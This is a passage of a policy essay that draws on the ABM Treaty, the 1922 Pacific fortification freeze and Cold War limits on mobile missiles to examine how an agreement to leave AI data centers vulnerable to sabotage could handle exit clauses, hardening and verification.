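Even with Russia, the line between a small attack and a large one is unclear. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) list the limited attacks that advocates of smaller defenses want to stop. One is an unauthorized launch by a single Russian submarine, which could involve 16 missiles and about 100 warheads. Another is a "ragged retaliation", meaning whatever a country can still fire after a first strike. In the invented example of states A and B, A had 100 warheads left to retaliate with. A defense that could stop the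 submarine's warheads could also stop A's, so A would have reason for alarm even if B built the defense only to guard against an unauthorized launch.

### Did leaving do any harm?

Russia's first reaction was mild. In *Pres. Putin's Response to US ABM Withdrawal*, Putin (2001) acknowledged that the treaty allowed withdrawal and said the decision was no surprise, but called it a mistake. He said Russia had long been able to overcome missile defenses. In *U.S. Welcomes Russia's Response to Decision on ABM Treaty* (2001), the White House welcomed his assurance that the decision did not threaten Russian security.

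In May 2002, before the US withdrawal took effect, the two presidents signed the Moscow Treaty, promising to cut each country's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. Russia did renounce START II the day after the ABM Treaty ended, but that 1993 treaty, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, had never entered into force.

Defenders of the withdrawal can point out that the United States and Russia kept reducing their arsenals for over a decade, although arms control advocates had feared they would stop without a promise to remain vulnerable. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the ceiling to 1,550 deployed warheads. Reductions probably continued because Russia could still get through American defenses without the treaty. The United States eventually deployed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 that the ABM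 Treaty would have allowed in one permitted area.

The critics reply that the harm came later. On the day the United States gave notice, the Arms Control Association (2001) predicted damage to relations with Russia, China and American allies, and to efforts against the spread of weapons. In March 2018 Putin unveiled a heavy multiple-warhead missile, a hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and presented them as Russia's response to the withdrawal. Sixteen years is a plausible time for developing new strategic weapons. But blaming Washington also suits Putin, and Soviet engineers had begun work on gliders in the 1980s in response to Reagan's missile defense plans.

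American policy has since expanded well beyond defense against rogue states. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that in January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a defense against missiles "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The program, now called Golden Dome, includes space-based interceptors, which Article V of the ABM Treaty banned. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said in September 2026 that its first stage would concentrate on attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on American leaders. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

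The Pentagon wants an initial capability by the summer of 2028 and a finished system in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). It is unclear whether Congress will pay for it. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested about $17.5 billion, nearly all of it outside the normal budget, and Senate appropriators have proposed about $9.8 billion. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system that carried out Trump's whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years.

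Lamb and Grego see no prospect of US defenses stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. They note that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over seven decades without demonstrating that it could intercept even one warhead under the conditions of a real nuclear attack. This is only partly reassuring, because even the expectation of a defense can prompt a rival to build more weapons. American planners in the 1960s built up their arsenal against a Soviet defense that existed mostly in their forecasts.

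Limits on offensive weapons also disappeared when New START expired on February 5, 2026. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington wanted a better deal that included China. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That period ended in August. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from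 unprecedented summit* (2026).

The critics have a stronger case about the 2020s than about the decade after the withdrawal, but the withdrawal is at most one cause of the present situation. The war in Ukraine and the growth of China's arsenal would have strained New START anyway. A treaty with the same Article XV would also have let Trump withdraw in 2025, as Bush had, though he would have had to give six months' notice and might have faced a harder argument in the Senate.

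### Who could supply a reason to harden data centers

If the United States and China agreed to leave their data centers exposed to each other, the sites would also be exposed to everyone else. Either government could later justify withdrawing in almost the same words the United States used in its diplomatic notes of 2001, with "data centers" in place of "national territory".

Russia is the closest equivalent of the third parties in Bush's argument. It is well behind in AI but has long-range missiles, and by the logic of MAIM it should fear an American or Chinese monopoly on superintelligence as much as the two leaders fear each other. The United States could not protect its data centers from Russian missiles while leaving them vulnerable to Chinese ones, because any protection against one would also work against the other.

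Regional powers have weaker weapons, but Iran already attacked data centers in 2026, and a government that wanted to harden its sites could cite that attack. Bush had to argue from forecasts in 2001, because nobody had ever fired a long-range missile at the United States. A regional power might attack a data center because an enemy's economy or army depends on it, even if the attacker doesn't care about superintelligence. The restraint that MAIM is supposed to produce would not apply in that case.

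Terrorists pose the least difficulty, because fences, guards and defenses against small drones would stop most of what they could attempt but would barely hinder a state with cruise missiles. Unlike the cities in the ABM Treaty, data centers allow their owners to choose protection that works against weak attackers but not strong ones. Burial, however, makes a site harder for anyone to destroy.

A state that wanted to escape its rival's threat of sabotage could also use a threat from Russia or Iran as a pretext, without having to prove that its rival had cheated. Russia could safely accept Bush's explanation because its missiles would still get through US defenses. A state relying on conventional strikes to stop a rival's AI project would have more reason to worry about a new bunker.

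### Better exit clauses

Negotiators could try to bring the third parties into the agreement, but the ABM Treaty gives no reason to expect success, since none of the governments that worried Washington were among the four that received its withdrawal notes. The current nuclear talks are no more encouraging. China rejects three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller, an estimated 620 warheads against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

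In AI, the incentives would be reversed. Russia would have few frontier data centers to expose and would gain an acknowledged opportunity to attack American and Chinese ones, so it might sign willingly. But its signature would not make those sites safer unless it also promised not to attack them, and that promise would be hard to reconcile with an agreement that relies on the threat of sabotage. At best, the members could agree that only certain kinds of project were legitimate targets, and terrorists would still not be bound by the agreement.

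An allowance for light defenses looks more useful. The agreement could list what owners may build, such as perimeter walls, anti-drone systems and short-range air defenses, and forbid burial and defenses against long-range missiles. A government could then answer most threats from terrorists, and many from regional powers, without leaving the agreement. The allowance would not address threats from Russia, and it would revive the old problem of distinguishing defenses against short-range missiles from defenses against long-range ones.

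Light defenses may also grow. Congress called for protection against "limited" attack in 1999, repealed that policy in December 2016 (as the amended act shows), and is now funding a program meant to defend against Russia and China as well. This growth all came after the treaty had lapsed, when the United States alone enforced the limit on itself, so a binding allowance for light defenses might hold better. It would need numbers or measurements, because each government can evidently define "limited" as it likes.

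The length of a treaty's notice period matters less than the time between the announcement of withdrawal and the first working defense. Crews in Alaska broke ground on interceptor silos within days of the treaty's end, and the first interceptor went into its silo in July 2004. Russia therefore had about two and a half years of warning, six months from the notice required by Article XV and the rest from the time construction took. An AI agreement could forbid excavation until the notice period expired, so that the whole period served as warning.

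How much warning that would give depends on how quickly owners could harden a site afterward. More warning also carries a risk. A state that announced it would bury its data centers in two years would be telling its rival how long they would remain easy to hit. The United States did not face this problem during the six-month notice period that began in December 2001, because nobody had a reason to attack it then.

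The ABM Treaty provided for consultation. Article XIII made the Standing Consultative Commission responsible for considering changes in the strategic situation, and Article XIV required a joint review every five years. Bush and Putin also talked repeatedly before the United States gave notice of withdrawal. The talks failed because the United States wanted a national missile defense and Russia wanted to keep the ban on one.

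A duty to consult might achieve more if the parties could also agree to temporary exceptions. If Iran threatened a particular American data center in the Gulf, for example, they could temporarily allow stronger air defenses at that site. The exit clause could require a state to request such an exception, and to name the attacker, before it gave notice. The American notes of 2001 would not have met that standard, because they did not name the "entities" they mentioned. A government determined to leave could still make the request and then decide for itself that its supreme interests were in danger, so the procedure would mostly help governments that wanted to stay.

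## The 1922 freeze on Pacific fortifications

Half a century before the ABM Treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to stop fortifying many of their Pacific islands. They did so in Article XIX of the Five-Power Treaty, a naval arms control agreement they signed with France and Italy in Washington on February 6, 1922. The article limited construction at particular sites, some of which Japan later attacked, and left those sites more vulnerable. In this respect, it is a closer precedent for a ban on hardening data centers than the ABM Treaty.

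### The bargain in Washington

In 1921 the three largest navies were building or planning more battleships than their governments wanted to pay for. The historian Thomas Buckley, in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), argues that neither Congress nor the American public would have paid to finish the fleet and also fortify the Pacific islands. Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, opened the conference that November by proposing that everyone stop building and scrap ships, leaving the United States, Britain and Japan with fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3. The treaty kept that ratio, limiting battleships and battle cruisers to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 tons for Japan.

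Japan's naval experts wanted a fleet 70 percent as large as the American one. In February 1920 the American chief of naval operations had said that his navy needed a three-to-two advantage over Japan's, or 1.5 to 1, to make up for its poor bases in the Pacific. The American advantage would be 1.67 to 1 if Japan accepted 60 percent, but only 1.43 to 1 if Japan got 70 percent.

Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, told Hughes and the British delegate Arthur Balfour on December 2 that he did not know how to justify 60 percent to his own people. He said that news of American fortifications in the Pacific alarmed the Japanese public, and that it would help if the United States agreed not to strengthen Guam, the Philippines or Hawaii. In return, Japan would leave Formosa (now Taiwan) and some smaller islands unfortified. The minutes of this conversation appear in Pell's *Memorandum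 of Conversation*, a record of a 1936 meeting of American officials. Hughes replied that he could consider the idea only if Japan also accepted the American naval proposal and a four-power treaty on the Pacific. Japan accepted both, and the final freeze did not cover Hawaii.

### Why the islands mattered

In a war with Japan, the American navy planned to send its battle fleet about 7,000 miles across the Pacific to the Philippines. William Braisted, in another chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, says the main difficulty was supply. The fleet would need fuel along the way, and damaged battleships would need a dry dock. Guam is about 1,500 miles from Tokyo and Manila about 1,900, but Pearl Harbor is nearly 3,900. With no major base west of Hawaii, a ship damaged off Japan would have had to sail most of the way back across the ocean for repairs.

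In September 1922 naval planners concluded that the United States could defeat Japan only by blockading it from a base within 500 miles of Tsushima, the islands between Japan and Korea. They estimated that supplying the fleet just for the Pacific crossing would take 35 percent of the American merchant marine and every American tanker. A floating dry dock could replace a fixed one, but building a floating dock big enough for the largest ships would take 18 months. The admirals on the navy's General Board refused to give it priority over new ships.

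A fortified Guam would also have helped to protect American territory. In 1920 a joint board of the army and navy concluded that a secure base there would allow American forces in the Philippines to deter an attack on those islands. After the treaty, planners assumed that Guam would fall at the start of a war. The freeze therefore made Japan safer by exposing the islands from which the American fleet could have threatened it. The United States gave up much of its ability to attack, whereas the ABM Treaty ensured that each side could retaliate by leaving the other's cities exposed.

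### What Article XIX froze

The text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), committed the three governments to keep the "status quo" in fortifications and naval bases as of the day of signing. They could not establish new fortifications or bases, expand facilities for repairing and maintaining naval forces, or increase coastal defenses. They could still repair and replace worn-out weapons and equipment, as was customary in peacetime.

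| Government | Places under the freeze | Places outside it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its Pacific islands, including Guam, the Philippines and the Aleutians | Hawaii, and islands near the coasts of the mainland, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone |
| British Empire | Hong Kong, and its Pacific islands east of longitude 110° east | Singapore, Australia and its territories, New Zealand, and islands near Canada |
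| Japan | The Kuriles, Bonins, Amami-Oshima, Ryukyus, Formosa and Pescadores, and any Pacific islands it acquired later | The main home islands |

Hughes had first tried to base the limits on purpose. On December 1 he distinguished a naval base, which might be offensive, from merely defensive fortifications. He also suggested letting either country fortify its islands if it notified the other, which could then cancel the whole naval agreement. The final text contains neither idea. A coastal gun on Guam that stops an enemy landing also protects a harbor from which a fleet can attack Japan, so a rule about purpose would have caused constant argument. The negotiators instead listed places and froze everything military on them. An observer who saw a new dock at Manila would not have needed to know its purpose to recognize a violation, whereas American officials spent years considering the purpose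 of the Krasnoyarsk radar.

Because the treaty defined the freeze by lines on a map, governments argued during the negotiations over where the lines would go, and each tried to keep its most valuable sites out of the freeze. Britain had chosen Singapore for a major naval base in 1919. Singapore lies about six degrees west of the 110° meridian, outside the freeze, so Britain could go on building there.

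The article also set no baseline for the guns and docks already on the islands. Each government had to report the names, dimensions and construction dates of its new capital ships and aircraft carriers, but none had to list its existing island defenses and facilities. Without such a list, improvements could pass as replacements. When Britain suggested in 1936 that a renewed freeze should allow the "modernization" of existing works, an American admiral immediately asked whether this would let his country send guns to the Philippines.

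### Compliance without inspection

American commanders looked for ways around the freeze but seem to have obeyed it. In May 1922 their joint board decided that Article XIX did not restrict mobile land and sea forces, although it thought a buildup in the Philippines unwise for the time being. It ordered strict compliance with the limits on fortifications and naval facilities ashore. The navy drew up secret plans for a portable base with floating docks. On Guam the United States effectively abandoned a seven-gun battery above the harbor that the treaty allowed it to keep.

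The treaty provided for no inspections, which Buckley counts among its weaknesses. Their absence probably mattered little on the American side, because Congress debated and voted on base spending in public, but Japan's islands were harder to watch.

The worst suspicions concerned islands that Article XIX did not cover. Japan had seized the Marshalls, the Carolines and most of the Marianas from Germany in the First World War, and they lay across the route from Hawaii to the Philippines. The League of Nations let Japan govern them under a "Class C" mandate, as though they were part of Japan, but forbade it to fortify them. That ban did not depend on the naval treaty. The Japanese navy soon handed the islands over to a civilian administration, according to *The Islands of the Japanese Mandate in 1937* by TIGHAR, a group that investigates the disappearance of the aviator Amelia Earhart.

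Japan later restricted foreigners' movements in the islands, and *British Naval Heritage in Micronesia* describes how the secrecy fed fears that it was building strongholds. In October 1935 a Japanese diplomat told the League's Mandates Commission that the islands were not fortified and that harbor spending was not excessive, but he evaded questions about their strategic value, according to Press Association's *No Fortifications*. A few months later, United Press Association's *Mandated Islands* reported that Japan had still given the League only a general account of its activities. The Spectator's *Japan's Island Wall* called the islands the most strategically important in the South Seas and asked whether they were fortified.

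The American government did not know whether Japan was meeting its obligations in the islands. *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (Walsh 1944), a history by the senator who chaired the Naval Affairs Committee, reproduces what the State Department told his committee in 1939. The department said that Japan had refused four requests for an American naval vessel to visit the islands, expressing regret each time, but that the United States had never raised Japan's obligations there with the Japanese government.

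The suspicions seem to have been premature. Most historians, including Mark Peattie, whose *Nan'yo* (1988) is a detailed history of Japanese rule in the islands, have found no good evidence that Japan fortified them before the late 1930s. The harbors and airfields it built earlier could serve warships and bombers as well as trade, so the date when military construction began depends partly on what counts as military. TIGHAR also cites Peattie against the theory that the civilian administration was a front for the military. If Peattie is right, Japan had little to hide on the islands for years while it refused to show them to foreigners. Inspections could have eased suspicions in the 1920s and warned other countries of military construction at the end of the 1930s.

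### From expiry to December 1941

The Five-Power Treaty was to remain in force until at least December 31, 1936, and any member could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice. Members did not have to cite extraordinary events as a reason for leaving, whereas the United States later cited such events when it left the ABM Treaty over threats from third parties. Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on the earliest possible date.

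Article XIX could have stayed in force after the rest of the treaty ended. In 1936 Britain proposed renewing it on its own, and Japan also wanted it to continue. Pell records that American officials decided against even discussing it. The diplomat Norman Davis called the freeze one link in a chain that Japan had already broken in three or four places. The United States had accepted the freeze as a concession to Japan, and saw no reason to continue it after Japan had rejected the limits on its fleet. But at the same meeting a general said that the army considered the Philippines indefensible, and an admiral called it absurd to talk of fortifying islands that the United States had left unfortified for 38 years. The officials were giving up limits on Japan's islands so that the United States would be free to fortify the Philippines, which they did not expect it to do.

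In 1938 Congress ordered a study of the navy's need for bases. In December a board under Rear Admiral Arthur Hepburn reported that Guam was "practically defenseless against determined attack" by a major power in the western Pacific. The board thought that with aircraft, submarines and a moderate garrison, the island could probably hold out until help arrived, and that a Japanese attack on the Philippines would then be risky. It believed a full fleet base at Guam would make the Philippines practically immune to a large attack.

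The navy asked for much less. Its bill included $5 million for a breakwater, dredging and seaplane ramps at Guam, out of $65 million for air bases in a dozen places. Admiral William Leahy, the chief of naval operations, estimated that it would take $80 million to make Guam difficult to capture and about $200 million to make it really safe. The chairman of the House committee promised that nobody intended to fortify the island. The House struck out the $5 million anyway in February 1939, by 205 votes to 168.

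Walsh is technically right that Congress therefore never voted on fortifying Guam, but opponents had assumed that the harbor works were a first step toward a fortified base. Congress paid for airfields on Midway and other islands but rejected the Guam improvements again in 1940, according to the Navy Department Library's *Building the Navy's Bases in World War II*. In February 1941 a congressional committee approved $4.7 million for the harbor, communications centers and bombproof shelters. Opponents had long argued that building there would offend Japan, according to the 1941 news story *Island bases get approval*.

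Japan attacked Guam on December 8, 1941, with about 5,900 troops against 547 American marines and sailors. The island surrendered two days later. In the Philippines, the forts that the United States had built at the entrance to Manila Bay before the treaty held out for about five months, until May 1942. That was longer than the 90 days army officers had predicted in 1928, but the fleet that was supposed to relieve the forts never came.

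### Did the freeze leave the United States exposed?

In the 1920s commentators admired the Washington Conference as a bold risk for peace. By the late 1930s many thought it had been wishful thinking, as naval officers had maintained from the start. The historian Ernest May describes this change in opinion in his foreword to the volume edited by Goldstein and Maurer. The editors write that Britain and the United States did not rearm quickly enough in the 1930s because of the Washington treaties.

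The evidence in the freeze's favor is that the signatories went almost 15 years without a race to build Pacific bases and nearly two decades without war with one another. The freeze was only partly responsible, because Japan's governments in the 1920s were willing to cooperate for other reasons. Japan also still attacked a country outside the treaty, seizing Manchuria from China in 1931 while the treaty was in force. Davis complained in 1936 that the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific for a pledge of political stability and had received extreme instability.

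It is hard to blame the freeze for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenseless, because Congress refused to fund the necessary bases both before and after it. Braisted notes that the navy had never obtained enough money for a main base in the western Pacific before 1922. After 1936, when the United States was free to build one, the House would not pay for a breakwater.

Perhaps 15 years of restraint had taught Congress to see any work on Guam as a provocation. Without the treaty, the navy might have won small sums each year and built a substantial base by 1941. Nobody can test either possibility. Even a strong base might have fallen, as Singapore did in February 1942 after Britain had spent years building it up.

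### Rebuilding at different speeds

When the freeze ended, all three governments regained the same legal right to build, but they did not use it equally. Almost seven years passed between Japan's notice and its attack on Guam, far longer than the six months' notice the ABM Treaty required and long enough to build almost anything the Hepburn Board wanted. Japan used the last few of those years to prepare bases in its mandated islands. The United States made almost no use of those years at Guam, because the navy needed approval from budget officials, committees and both houses of Congress, any of which could refuse.

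A long notice period for an agreement on data centers would therefore help only a government that was ready to act on the warning. American companies own most of the sites in the United States and might not want to pay for burying them, while China's government could order the work. But the United States might instead move faster, since its companies have a great deal of money and build quickly when they expect a profit. Before signing, each side would want to know how long it would need to catch up if the other started digging the day after the agreement ended.

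Negotiators could let both sides prepare designs and survey sites while the limits are in force, so that neither has to start from scratch if they end. But preparation would also shorten breakout time, which is how long a state needs to go from compliance to a position the agreement was meant to prevent. Lifting the limits in stages after a withdrawal, with shallow or partial protection allowed first, might give the slower side time to respond without making a sudden breakout easier.

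The freeze also shows the risk of trading a promise to stay vulnerable for something unrelated. Hughes accepted limits on bases to get limits on battleships, and when Japan abandoned the battleship limits, American officials saw no point in keeping the limits on bases. For example, if China agreed not to bury its data centers in return for access to American chips, a later dispute over chips could end the ban on burial even if both governments still benefited from it.

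Restrictions on one kind of military construction can also push governments toward another. May cites the political scientist Hedley Bull, who observed that limits on battleships encouraged navies to develop aircraft carriers and submarines. The American plan for a portable base was a similar response to Article XIX. Owners who could not bury their data centers would have a stronger reason to scatter or hide them, so a ban that covered only hardening could make AI projects harder to find.

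## Cold War limits on mobile and hidden missiles

The 1922 treaty covered islands, whose locations were fixed and known. Half a century later, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit mobile missiles that could be hidden, and took almost two decades to agree on rules. Those rules let each side check how many mobile missiles the other had, but not where they all were at a given moment. An agreement to keep data centers vulnerable would need to let each side check both the number of data centers and their locations.

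### Easy to count or hard to hit

An intercontinental missile in a concrete silo is easy to count, because satellites can watch the construction and the silo never moves. By the late 1970s, it was also becoming an easy target. *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing* (Soule and Davison, 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, projected that the Soviet Union would be able to destroy more than 90 percent of American land-based missiles by the early to middle 1980s. A missile that keeps moving on a truck or a train is much harder to destroy, which strengthens its owner's ability to strike back after an attack.

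Mobility also makes missiles hard to count. If a satellite photographs ten launchers on Monday and ten launchers 300 kilometers away on Thursday, analysts may not be able to tell whether there are ten or twenty. A state could use that uncertainty to exceed an agreed limit, and a rival that suspected cheating might build more missiles as a precaution.

### Attempts at a ban

The superpowers at first left mobile missiles out of their limits. Article I of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), signed alongside the ABM Treaty, stopped new construction of "fixed" launchers on land. The American delegation had wanted to ban mobile launchers too, because they would be difficult to verify. According to the Aerospace Corporation, Soviet negotiators replied that neither side had any, so a freeze should not apply to them, and they also opposed a ban in any later agreement.

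On May 20, 1972, six days before the signing, the Americans withdrew their proposal and instead declared unilaterally that the United States would consider the deployment of mobile launchers "inconsistent with the objectives" of the agreement. The Soviet Union promised nothing. If the "formal understandings" that Hendrycks and colleagues want for data centers took this form, they would state one government's objections without committing the other to anything.

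The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed on June 18, 1979, included a temporary ban on mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. The *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States and the Soviet Union* (State Department, 1979) barred each side from deploying these launchers, or flight-testing missiles from them, through December 31, 1981. After that date, mobile launchers would count toward the treaty's general ceilings unless the two governments agreed to extend the ban.

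The United States gave up little by agreeing to the ban. It was planning its own mobile missile, the MX, but the first test flight was not due until January 1983 and the first deployment until July 1986, according to *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. The ban also never took legal effect. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering SALT II, as the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* recounts, and neither country ratified it. Both still honored the treaty's terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

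SALT II also repeated the 1972 rule against "deliberate concealment measures" and made it more specific. The agreed statements, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, define these as measures taken deliberately to hinder verification by satellites and other remote sensors. Neither side could put shelters over its silos that blocked the other's view, or hide which missile belonged with which launcher during tests. The two governments also exchanged counts of their land-based launchers, 1,054 for the United States and 1,398 for the Soviet Union. They did not list the launchers' locations, but this hardly mattered while every launcher was fixed and visible from space.

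In November 1985, during the talks that led to the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), the Reagan administration proposed banning mobile intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union had begun deploying the road-mobile SS-25 that year and was about to deploy a rail-mobile missile. It was unwilling to give up new weapons whose main advantage was that the United States would have trouble locating them to attack them. In September 1989 the first Bush administration dropped the proposal, on condition that Congress fund American mobile missiles.

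The American position on mobile missiles changed with American weapons programs. Washington wanted a ban in 1972 but accepted only a temporary one when it was planning the MX. It proposed a permanent ban after canceling the mobile version of the MX, then dropped the proposal when it hoped to build mobile missiles again. A government's support for a ban on burying or hiding data centers would probably also depend on whether it was planning to do either.

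### The MX shelters

Carter's plan for the MX, which he announced in September 1979, was the most elaborate attempt to make missiles both countable and hidden. The Air Force would move 200 missiles, each with ten warheads, at random among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. According to *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, a history from DSIAC, a Defense Department information center, the shelters would stand about a mile apart so that one warhead could not destroy two.

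Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters. An enormous covered vehicle would carry either the missile or a simulator between the shelters, so that an observer could not tell which one held the missile. An attacker who knew where all 200 missiles were could try to destroy them with 200 accurate warheads, but one who knew only the clusters would need 4,600, assuming that each warhead destroyed one shelter. With 2,300 warheads, the attacker could expect to destroy about 100 missiles, leaving the defender about 100 missiles with 1,000 warheads for retaliation.

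For arms control, the Soviet Union also had to be able to confirm that the shelters held 200 missiles and not 4,600. The GAO described how the designers meant to arrange this:

- Crews would assemble every missile in one separate area, in view of satellites, and take it to its cluster along a dedicated road.
- A barrier would close off each cluster. Crews would have to remove it to bring in another missile, which would leave visible traces.
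- Each shelter would have two ports in its roof under five feet of earth. At least once a year crews would dig them out and open them so that satellites could look inside.

Opening the ports on all 23 shelters in a cluster would show that only one held a missile. It would also reveal which one, but that information would be useless once crews had closed the ports and shuffled the missile and the simulators again.

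Making the missiles countable raised the system's cost. Vertical shelters would have been the cheapest, but Soule and Davison noted that concerns that nobody could monitor how many missiles they held led the administration to consider horizontal ones. The Air Force put the cost of the extra verification features at about $1 billion. GAO thought some of them unnecessary, especially the roof ports, because the controlled assembly should already prevent the United States from adding missiles unseen. But the Pentagon hoped to set a precedent that would make any new Soviet mobile missile equally easy to check. *Arms control and the MX*, a University of Southern California study, concludes that overall the agreements let missiles become more capable but limited their ability to survive an attack.

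The plan also depended on a limit on Soviet warheads, since a rival with enough of them could simply hit every shelter. Soule and Davison estimated what a version with vertical shelters would cost if 1,000 American warheads had to survive an attack:

| Soviet missile force | Soviet warheads | Cost in billions of 1980 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper cuts than SALT II required | 3,900 | 27 |
| Within SALT II, no response to the shelters | 5,928 | 35 |
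| Within SALT II, as many warheads as possible | 8,200 | 41 |
| Beyond SALT II, more missiles with more but smaller warheads | 23,000 | 63 |

SALT II did not limit how many missiles a state could keep in storage. Even the suspicion of hidden Soviet missiles would have been costly for the United States, because doubling the number of its shelters to guard against 4,500 extra warheads would have added as much as $14 billion.

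In February 1981, GAO warned that without a treaty the Soviets could build enough warheads to neutralize the MX. By then, the Senate had not acted on SALT II for a year. The Pentagon believed that the United States could match any Soviet buildup, because a shelter would cost no more than a warhead. Ronald Reagan rejected the shelters on October 2, 1981, arguing that the Soviet Union could add missiles as quickly and cheaply as the United States could add shelters. These two estimates are similar. If a shelter and a warhead cost about the same, neither government can end the contest by building more, and the outcome depends on which one is willing to keep paying longer.

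The shelters also had powerful opponents in Nevada and Utah, including the Mormon church. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*, which defends basing the missile on land, says that the Reagan administration took office aware of the plan's "troubling political questions". Reagan's alternative did little to help the missiles survive an attack. Ronald Zwart recounts that the program shrank from 200 missiles in a survivable system to 50 in existing, vulnerable silos. Local opposition and cost probably mattered a good deal, since vulnerability alone would have been a strange reason to reject the shelters in favor of vulnerable silos.

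### Open roofs and small garages

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on December 8, 1987, eliminated a whole class of shorter-range missiles. One was the Soviet SS-20, which was mobile and could be hidden and quickly redeployed (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). A total ban is easier to verify than a limit, because one confirmed sighting proves a violation. But the SS-25 remained legal, so American inspectors had to make sure the Soviets were not hiding an SS-20 inside a slightly larger SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012).

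The treaty allowed American inspectors to monitor the gates of the factory at Votkinsk, where workers assembled the SS-25, for up to 13 years. It also required each country, on request, to open the roofs of the launcher garages at a chosen base and bring the missiles out for satellites to see (Reagan Library, 1987). This rule formally applied to both countries, but only the Soviet Union had road-mobile missiles with the SS-25's range.

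The INF rule was a stopgap that would expire after three years, or sooner if a treaty on long-range weapons took effect. START I, signed on July 31, 1991, made similar displays permanent, but it did not enter into force until December 1994, about three and a half years after the INF rule had expired.

| | INF Treaty | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Latest start of the display | 6 hours after the request | 12 hours after the request |
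| End of the display | 12 hours after the request | 18 hours after the request |
| Requests allowed each year | 6 | 7 |
| What a state could ask to see | The launchers at one base | Launchers at one base, in areas housing at most 10 percent of the road-mobile force |

START I allowed mobile missiles but capped them. According to the State Department's *START Treaty*, each side could have up to 6,000 warheads, with at most 1,100 of them on mobile intercontinental missiles, and no more than 250 spare missiles for mobile launchers. Each mobile missile carried a unique identifier, and inspectors could monitor the factories that produced them, so each side could keep a running count of the other's missiles without having to find them later.

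The treaty also restricted where road-mobile launchers could be based. Their garages had to be in "restricted areas" of at most five square kilometers, with no more than ten launchers in each. Every restricted area lay inside a "deployment area" of up to 125,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Mississippi, where the launchers could make routine movements. The owner could not build garages in a restricted area for more launchers than it had declared there. This ruled out anything like the MX plan for road-mobile missiles, because most of the garages in that plan were spares.

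Article V of START I also banned underground facilities that ballistic missile submarines could enter. This is a closer precedent for a ban on underground data centers than anything in the ABM Treaty, although its purpose was presumably to let satellites count submarines in port. Submarines were still free to hide at sea.

The treaty's ban on concealment had a similar exception. It dropped the word "deliberate" from the older rule but exempted "cover or concealment practices" at missile bases and in deployment areas. A country could therefore hide a launcher in a forest, as long as it had accounted for that launcher.

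The negotiators had made mobile missiles countable partly by basing them in small restricted areas, which also made them easier to hit. In peacetime many launchers would still be in these areas, where a single nuclear explosion could destroy up to ten of them. The physicist Art Hobson compared ways of basing missiles and found that mobile ones were stable if they were spread at random over large areas, but not if they were concentrated at known garrisons. He estimated that one to three missile submarines could destroy a garrisoned force of 500 warheads with little warning.

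They made up for this by letting the missiles leave. Each side could hold up to two exercise dispersals of at most 30 days each in any two calendar years, and inspectors could check afterward that a base did not have too many launchers. In a crisis, a state could declare an "operational dispersal", with no limit on its length or the number of weapons involved. It had to notify the other side, but could then suspend inspections, displays and most other notifications. Notifications had to resume within three days of the end of the dispersal, and the rights to inspect and request displays resumed after four days. The other side could then ask for two extra displays within 30 days.

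These rules seem to have suited the Soviet Union's needs better than America's. The administration of President George H. W. Bush had wanted to keep the option of making two American missiles mobile, but Bush canceled both mobile versions in September 1991, two months after signing START I. In practice, the limits on mobile launchers therefore applied only to the Soviet Union.

### Counting compute and locating it

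Governments that wanted to cap each other's compute could borrow much from START I. Inspectors could count AI chips leaving the factory, as START I inspectors counted missiles at Votkinsk, and each chip could carry an identifier. Owners could then show a sample of their chips on request. The cap would apply wherever the chips were, so owners might be able to keep some locations secret.

An agreement meant to preserve the threat of sabotage could not let states hide their AI projects, even if it verified how many chips they had. A state deciding whether to attack a rival's project needs to know its current location. If the United States had built the MX shelters, the Soviet Union could have been certain that they held exactly 200 missiles and still not have known which 200 shelters to hit. An attacker who knew the verified total of Chinese or American chips would face the same problem if the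 chips' owner could hide the sites.

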